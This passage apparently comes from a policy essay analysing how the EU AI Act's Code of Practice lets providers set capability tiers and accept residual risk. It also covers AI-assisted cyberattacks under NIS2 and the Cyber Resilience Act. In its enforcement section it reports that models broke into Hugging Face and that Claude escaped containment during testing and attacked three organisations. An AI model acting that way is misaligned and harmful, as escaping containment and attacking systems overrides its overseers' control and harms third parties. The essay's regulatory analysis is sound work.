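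The last column matters because the Code requires a framework to describe the safeguards the company would need at each tier. Reaching a higher tier does not have to stop a release. The company accepts a given level of ability together with a given set of safeguards.

A result of 6 points puts the model in tier 2. But each volunteer had only one conversation, while a real campaign could use the model to talk to the same voter every evening for a month. If the provider adds a safety margin of 1 point to account for this, the model stays in tier 2. If it adds 3 points, the model moves to tier 3 and the provider loses most of its customers. The same measurement can therefore lead to either tier, depending on the margin the provider chooses.

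Suppose the company chooses the larger margin, starts vetting customers and repeats the assessment. The model is as persuasive as before, but fewer people can misuse it. The company must report the results to the AI Office in a Model Report, which compares the risk with safeguards in place (in substance, the residual risk) to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities (the original risk). The safeguards must also be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", so they have to work against people who try to get around them.

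### Capability lines and probability lines

The tiers in this example tell the company what to do, but they do not reveal how likely a distorted election remains afterwards. A framework could state that directly. Here are three invented rules for the same model:

| Type of rule | When the company may release a tier 3 model | Does it fit Measure 4.1? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | When the listed safeguards are in place | Yes, if the company can justify why they are enough |
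| Probability only | When the yearly chance of a changed election result is below 1 in 10,000, with the tiers ignored | No, because manipulation is a specified risk |
| Both | When the listed safeguards bring that chance below 1 in 10,000 | Yes, again with a justification |

The capability rule is the easiest to apply because an auditor can check whether the safeguards exist. But two companies with identical tiers might be accepting very different risks without knowing it. The combined rule sets a criterion for accepting residual risk that outsiders could debate, but that risk is difficult to quantify.

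To estimate it, the provider could divide the scenario into steps and multiply their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded:

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A group tries this in a given year | 10% | 60% |
| It gets past the safeguards | 5% | 50% |
| It avoids detection until the vote | 10% | 50% |
| It changes the result | 0.1% | 5% |
| All four | 1 in 2 million | About 1 in 133 |

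None of these ranges looks absurd given how little evidence there is, but the highest answer is 15,000 times the lowest. The 1-in-10,000 line falls between them, so the company could cite the same analysis to justify either releasing the model or holding it back.

Combining all the low estimates, and then all the high ones, exaggerates the spread if the errors are independent, because some would probably cancel out. A simulation that drew values at random from each range would usually give a narrower result. But the errors may well be connected, since a group skilled enough to beat the safeguards is probably also good at avoiding detection. Asking more experts may narrow the range only by averaging their opinions, without adding evidence. Severity is hardly easier to estimate, since the harm from a stolen election has no obvious value in euros.

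Requiring capability tiers makes sense because a provider can test now how persuasive its model is, whereas the probability of harm depends on people the provider doesn't know. But someone still has to explain why tier 3 begins at 8 points rather than 5 or 12, and any sensible explanation will appeal to how much harm a more persuasive model is likely to cause. The choice of threshold therefore still involves a judgement about probability, but one that is harder to see and criticise.

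The Code does require one kind of forecast, which concerns models' abilities rather than harm. For each risk with tiers, the company must estimate in its framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It may give this estimate as a probability distribution. The forecast helps the company prepare safeguards in time.

### Acceptance by comparison

The Code sometimes allows a provider to rely on a comparison with other models. If a released model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, its provider need not give outside evaluators free access to it or publish a summary of its Model Report. A model can qualify as a reference by going through the full process or, subject to further conditions, by having been on the market before the Code was published. An older model can therefore serve as a reference without having gone through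 the formal acceptance decision.

The Code also exempts a model from the security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. This makes some sense, because a thief would gain little by stealing the exempt model, and the theft would add little danger. But the comparison does not show that the danger from the downloadable model was acceptable.

For other models, the provider must choose which attackers its security has to withstand. These must include insiders, and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. Like the Cybersecurity Act's reference to "significant skills and resources", this test is based on the attacker's ability, but it is more concrete. A foreign intelligence service could easily spend more, and the Code covers such attackers only through a general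 reference to "other expected threat actors".

### Fundamental rights outside the list

None of the four specified risks is a risk to fundamental rights as such, although harmful manipulation can affect those rights. Critics say this omission makes rights easier to neglect. A provider must assess manipulation even if it thinks the risk is small, but it could drop large-scale discrimination at the identification stage by concluding that the risk is not systemic, for instance because older models are just as biased. That argument would be a serious one on the reading of "specific to" that Hacker and colleagues think prevails. Even if the provider kept discrimination on its list, it could replace the capability tiers with other criteria.

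The Commission's description of the rules is broader than the Code's list. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists threats to fundamental rights alongside the four specified risks as examples of the large-scale harm that providers must address.

The list can be defended on practical grounds, because capability tiers work best when a more able model is also more dangerous. That is plausible for weapons and manipulation, but a more able model may be less biased than its predecessor. The Code also names discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, so a provider cannot overlook it. Still, Carey's warning that companies will favour harms they can measure seems apt, because the rules are strictest where capability tests are most useful and leave more discretion where someone has to judge whether a person's rights have been respected.

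### Who sets the line

The provider writes the tiers, picks the safety margin, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. The Code does not specify who takes the final decision and requires only a description of how the provider reached it. The NIS2 rules for digital companies, by contrast, assign the decision to management bodies or accountable people. The Code does recommend that a board committee oversee systemic risk and that a senior executive who is not responsible for research or products monitor it. However, it also recommends that the executives who manage the risk be those who run the business activities that create it.

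A company must explain in its framework whether input from governments and others affects the decision to proceed and, if so, how. Outsiders may have little influence, because a company that gives them no role can say so in the framework.

The company must give its framework final approval at least two weeks before release and within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model. The AI Office receives the framework within five business days of that approval. The four-week deadline should usually give the AI Office more time, but if a company notifies late, a new framework could arrive only about a week before release. The Model Report, which contains "a detailed justification" of why the risks are acceptable, is due by the day of release. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days later, as long as the company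 sends an interim version with the justification without delay.

The AI Office does not approve the tiers or the release at any step in the process. It can challenge them afterwards, using powers that *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes as escalating. It can demand documents, then evaluate the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and then require the provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding.

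The AI Office can therefore overrule a company that has accepted too much risk, but it would have to explain what was wrong with the company's limit. In the manipulation example, it could argue that a threshold of 8 points was not "appropriate", which the Code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something better. "Best practice" means what is "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so if all the leading companies chose 8 points, their agreement would count in favour of the threshold. The AI Office could reply that the state of the art, which the Code often requires, has to go beyond best practice, but the industry would still have set the baseline.

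### Expertise or self-regulation?

Supporters of delegation can point out that the companies know their models best and can test them months before anyone else. The AI Office would struggle to do this work itself. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The experts who led the drafting of the chapter had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. In their statement on the Code, they praised the existing staff but warned that it was nobody's job to study developments at the frontier of AI.

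Delegation also makes the rules easier to change, because a company can update its framework in weeks. If the legislature had fixed a threshold for persuasion in 2024, it would probably have chosen the wrong measure, and correcting it would have required new legislation.

Critics can reply that this is the problem, because a company earns money if its next model is judged acceptable. When a model approaches tier 3, the company can add safeguards or rewrite tier 3. The Code makes a rewrite harder to hide, since every update needs a changelog that explains what changed and why, and the AI Office sees the unredacted version. The public sees a summary at most. On this view, the regulated companies define their own duty, and the AI Office is left to check them against criteria they wrote.

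The case for letting companies measure risk is much stronger than the case for letting them decide what risk is acceptable. Knowing how to test a model's powers of persuasion gives a company no special authority to decide how much election interference Europeans should tolerate. For high-risk systems, Levy and Perl would separate the two tasks by having a public authority set the acceptable level. For systemic risks, that authority would face the wide ranges in the table above, so a single probability would probably not work.

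A more practical step would be for the AI Office to publish minimum tiers or safety margins for the four specified risks. It receives every signatory's framework, so it can compare them in a way no single company can. The drafting experts asked it to supplement the Code with continuing guidance, though not specifically on this point.

### Who signed and what applies to the others

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code. xAI, which Soares calls "X", signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the promise about acceptable risk. Meta has not signed any of the Code.

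Meta must still comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers may demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. But the Commission's guidelines give them a reason to sign. Christoph notes that signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail.

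The difference matters most for acceptance. A provider outside the Code has not made the Code's commitments to define risk tiers and to proceed only if the risks are acceptable. If it reduced its risks and released its model without judging whether the remaining risk was acceptable, the AI Office would have to argue that the duty to "mitigate" in Article 55 implies such a judgement. That is a reasonable reading, since a company can't know whether it has mitigated enough without deciding how much is enough, but the requirement is not explicit in the article.

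### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Before then, the European Commission said its first choice would be "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, with formal powers available if those were not enough. A letter from researchers and civil-society organisations called for a firmer start. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The EU also faced pressure in the other direction. President Trump had accused it of "robbing" American companies after it announced a fine for Google under a different law.

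The AI Office began using its formal powers quickly. Detailed rules on model evaluations and fine proceedings entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

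Two incidents from the summer then became the main test. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

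The AI Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, contributed questions. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment and state whether the EU was affected, as the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains. They also had to describe how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices as a result. This last question is closely related to the decision on whether a risk is acceptable, because under the Code a serious incident can be a reason to reassess a framework and update the justification in a Model Report.

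By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing to open them in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Even if proceedings open, a fine could take a long time. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases under the Digital Services Act within months of the Act's duties taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

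The AI Act may not cover either incident, because it exempts research activities and both happened during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

The Code is clearer on this point because it covers both development before release and a company's own use of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, and the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act. If the exemption covers the tests, a company's decision that they were safe to run would be subject to the promise it made in the Code, but the Commission could not fine it for breaking that promise.

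## AI-assisted hacking as a risk under both sets of law

Cyber offence is one of the four risks that every provider following the Code of Practice must assess. If a model can help people break into computer systems, its provider has to decide whether that systemic risk is acceptable. A hospital or a router maker has reason to raise its estimate of how likely an attack is because of the same ability. Hospitals are already expected to consider that likelihood under NIS2, and router makers will have to do so under the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027.

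### The evidence from autumn 2026

On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. It had seen the rise since September (NCSC, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). The agency attributed the rise to attackers combining existing hacking software with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

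One target was the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act against model providers. *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the Commission detected an "AI-generated" attack on 22 October and took several applications offline. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days, according to *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026).

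The clearest numbers come from Japan, where companies must report breaches of personal data. The Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a short paper on recent trends, counts the reports that involved unauthorised access:

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 |
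| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

These figures are preliminary and include no information about AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the website Nippon.com, says only that people believe many of the breaches are linked to AI tools. A company and its contractor may both report the same breach, so the 830 reports may cover fewer than 830 attacks.

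In a joint statement on 5 December, the model providers Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so the discovery did not make any product weaker, but an AI model can now help someone find them.

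### When past incidents stop being a guide

Japan's September rate implied about 162 reports for the first 16 days of October. The actual number was five times as high.

Suppose a hospital estimates a 2% yearly chance of an attack that would cost it EUR 5 million. Its expected loss is EUR 100,000 a year, which is below its limit of EUR 250,000, so it accepts the risk. If the likelihood then rises to 10%, the expected loss becomes EUR 500,000 a year, twice the limit. The risk is no longer acceptable by the hospital's own criterion, even though the hospital has changed nothing and its original decision was reasonable.

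Incident data may reveal such a change too late. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but a comparable rise in attacks was not yet visible. On 3 November, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) notes that experts had still not seen exploitation grow in step with the number of flaws companies were discovering. Three weeks later, the NCSC dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September, so a hospital that waited for the statistics would have acted more than two months late.

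Tests of AI models can give an earlier warning. On 1 December the NCSC told organisations to reassess their cyber risk after two models solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). It is sensible to revise a likelihood on evidence of capability, but the hospital cannot work out from the test result whether its 2% should become 3% or 20%.

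### One cause, many victims

Better attack tools make a serious attack more likely for many organisations at once, which one organisation's risk assessment easily misses. If 1,000 hospitals each face an independent 2% chance of a serious attack each year, about 20 hospitals will suffer one in a typical year, and a year in which 100 do is practically impossible.

Now suppose the chance is 1% in nine years out of ten, but 11% in the tenth, when a powerful new tool spreads among criminals. Each hospital's average chance is still 2% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11%), but the country will have about 10 victims in most years and about 110 in the bad one. Every hospital could enter the correct likelihood in its risk matrix, and none of the matrices would show the risk of a year with 110 victims.

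The harm to each hospital would probably be greater in the bad year too. Specialists who restore computer systems would have too many clients, and a hospital that normally sends emergency patients to its neighbour might find the neighbour offline as well. The hospitals fail together because they face the same attackers with the same tools, whereas in the earlier example of the power company, one failure caused the others.

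A shared supplier can have a similar effect. In Japan, breaches at providers of cloud services for businesses numbered fewer than 10 a month until the summer, but reached 52 of 237 breaches in November, according to a survey reported in *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). A single attack on 13 November, on the KARTE service run by a company called Plaid, affected about 2,200 client companies. (The survey's totals are not comparable with the commission's, which count reports.)

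### Risk that the provider accepts and others bear

A model provider is better placed than any hospital to see this common cause, because it can test what its model adds to an attacker's abilities. Under the Code, the provider also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose that, even with safeguards, a new model raises each hospital's yearly chance of an attack from 2% to 2.5%. Each hospital's expected loss grows by EUR 25,000 a year. Across 1,000 hospitals, that means an average of five more attacks and EUR 25 million more in losses each year. The provider may judge this acceptable given the model's benefits, but the hospitals bear the losses and had no part in the decision. Their own tolerance levels do not limit what the provider may accept.

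The autumn's evidence does not show that a particular provider's decision caused a particular breach. The open models the NCSC mentions may come from companies that never signed the Code, or may be too small to count as systemic-risk models. Illegal resale fits the argument better, because when resellers get around a provider's access restrictions, the resulting attacks are part of the residual risk.

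Providers may also measure the wrong thing. According to the NCSC, the new tools give a typical attacker no new capability, but they make familiar attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. A provider whose risk tiers depend on the hardest attack its model can complete might record no change even as easy attacks become much cheaper. The Code's description of cyber offence includes lowering the barriers for attackers and scaling up attacks, so the AI Office would have grounds to object. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI suggested to Soares that enforcement could start with cyber risks.

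### Does the hospital find out?

Both bodies of law require companies to share information about risk, but very little of it would tell a hospital or a router maker what a model provider has accepted:

| Information | Who receives it | What the hospital or router maker learns |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's Model Report, with its reasons for accepting the risk | AI Office | At most what is in a published summary |
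| AI Act documentation for companies that build on a model | Those companies | The model's capabilities and limits, if it builds on the model itself |
| Reports of serious incidents involving a model | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing directly |
| Warnings from national response teams under NIS2 | Organisations in the sectors covered | Current threats, without the provider's decision |
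| Notice of an exploited flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act | Authorities and the product's users | The flaw and how to limit the damage |

NIS2 also requires organisations to examine the security of their direct suppliers, but the provider of the model an attacker uses need not be one of the hospital's suppliers. Neither body of law obliges that provider to tell the hospital how much cyber risk the provider has accepted.

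Publishing the full Model Report would solve only part of the problem. The hospital needs a likelihood for its risk assessment, but the report may use a capability tier and a list of safeguards to justify accepting the risk. Full publication could also help attackers.

The joint statement on cryptography shows that a limited disclosure can give manufacturers enough to act on. Anthropic and OpenAI reported the weaknesses to the US government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, and withheld their methods. The statement names no algorithms, so a European router maker can't tell from it which of its products are affected. But the maker can learn from it that it should move to the post-quantum standards, which it can do without knowing how likely an attack is. Both companies intend to move their own systems by the first half of 2027, which gives the maker a benchmark for how fast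 to move.

### Do AI agents break the Cyber Resilience Act?

In July 2026, Mayoral-Vilches argued that AI agents which find and exploit flaws had already undermined the Cyber Resilience Act, most of which does not yet apply. On this view, the act depends on four unstated premises:

- Finding flaws takes scarce human skill.
- A manufacturer can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale.
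- Exploitation is rare enough for each case to stand out.
- Manufacturers can fix flaws before attackers use them.

Mayoral-Vilches thinks the act can still work without the first premise, because a manufacturer with too many flaws to handle can document which ones matter most, but that it "breaks" without the other three. A camera could pass its conformity assessment and become easy to attack a week later, after an AI agent found a flaw for about $100. The manufacturer would not have to repeat the assessment, because nobody has substantially modified the camera.

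Among flaws with a known exploit, the median time from disclosure to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 days in 2023 and zero in 2025. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that attackers exploit under 1% of all recorded flaws and that most of the fall came before capable AI agents, but treats the early fall as support for the paper's thesis. The early fall supports the claim that scheduled updates are too slow, but it weakens the claim that AI agents caused the act to fail.

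Mayoral-Vilches also reports that a common score for predicting exploitation no longer helps manufacturers set priorities, because attackers exploited high-scoring flaws later than low-scoring ones. But the data include only exploited flaws, so they cannot show whether the score separates these from the far larger number that attackers ignore, which is mainly what a manufacturer wants to know.

The main legal claim, that the act has "no variable for the adversary", goes too far. Article 13, which Mayoral-Vilches quotes, requires a risk assessment "updated as appropriate during a support period". Better attackers make an incident more likely, so a manufacturer must take them into account. Authorities can also act against a compliant product that presents a significant risk. The camera's original declaration was not false, because the act's ban covers only flaws known at the time of sale.

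The argument is stronger on timing. The words "as appropriate" let the manufacturer decide when attackers have improved enough to justify a new assessment. Buyers can't tell from the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU rules, whether the manufacturer reassessed the risk last week or three years ago.

Mayoral-Vilches also predicts that constant automated attacks will make the duty to report exploited flaws unworkable. The evidence so far is against this. Attempted attacks do not trigger the duty, and the NCSC found the AI-driven activity easy to detect, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier.

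The proposed remedy is a defensive AI agent that continuously tests and protects each product. In trials, such an agent reduced attackers' success from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which makes the defensive system, so independent trials would be more convincing. In separate contests that the paper cites, defending agents did better than attacking ones, but their lead was no longer statistically significant once they had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion. Martin reports that David Chismon of the NCSC also thinks AI will favour attackers for now.

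A legal duty to use such agents would therefore be premature. Mayoral-Vilches's suggestion to assess products against a regularly updated description of attackers' abilities is more practical. Evaluators under the Cybersecurity Act already grade products by the attackers they can resist.

### Old weaknesses and ordinary defences

The NCSC's account of the autumn is much less dramatic. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen, according to Martin. But an attacker can now find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

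This suggests that existing risk methods still work. A competent assessment would have identified the forgotten key and the need to delete it. The error was accepting the risk, or never reviewing that decision. Horne blamed vulnerabilities that organisations had "tolerated for far too long", and many had presumably tolerated them because an attack seemed unlikely. With an up-to-date likelihood, the same formula would show that the risk is no longer acceptable.

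The NCSC's reassurance applies to the attacks it had seen by November. A week later, the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Good practice also has limits when an organisation does not control the weakness. The 2,200 companies affected by the KARTE breach could not have secured Plaid's systems. A well-run hospital also cannot fix the mathematics of an encryption method it shares with its bank and suppliers. It can switch to a newer standard, but its connections to them will be safe only when they switch too.
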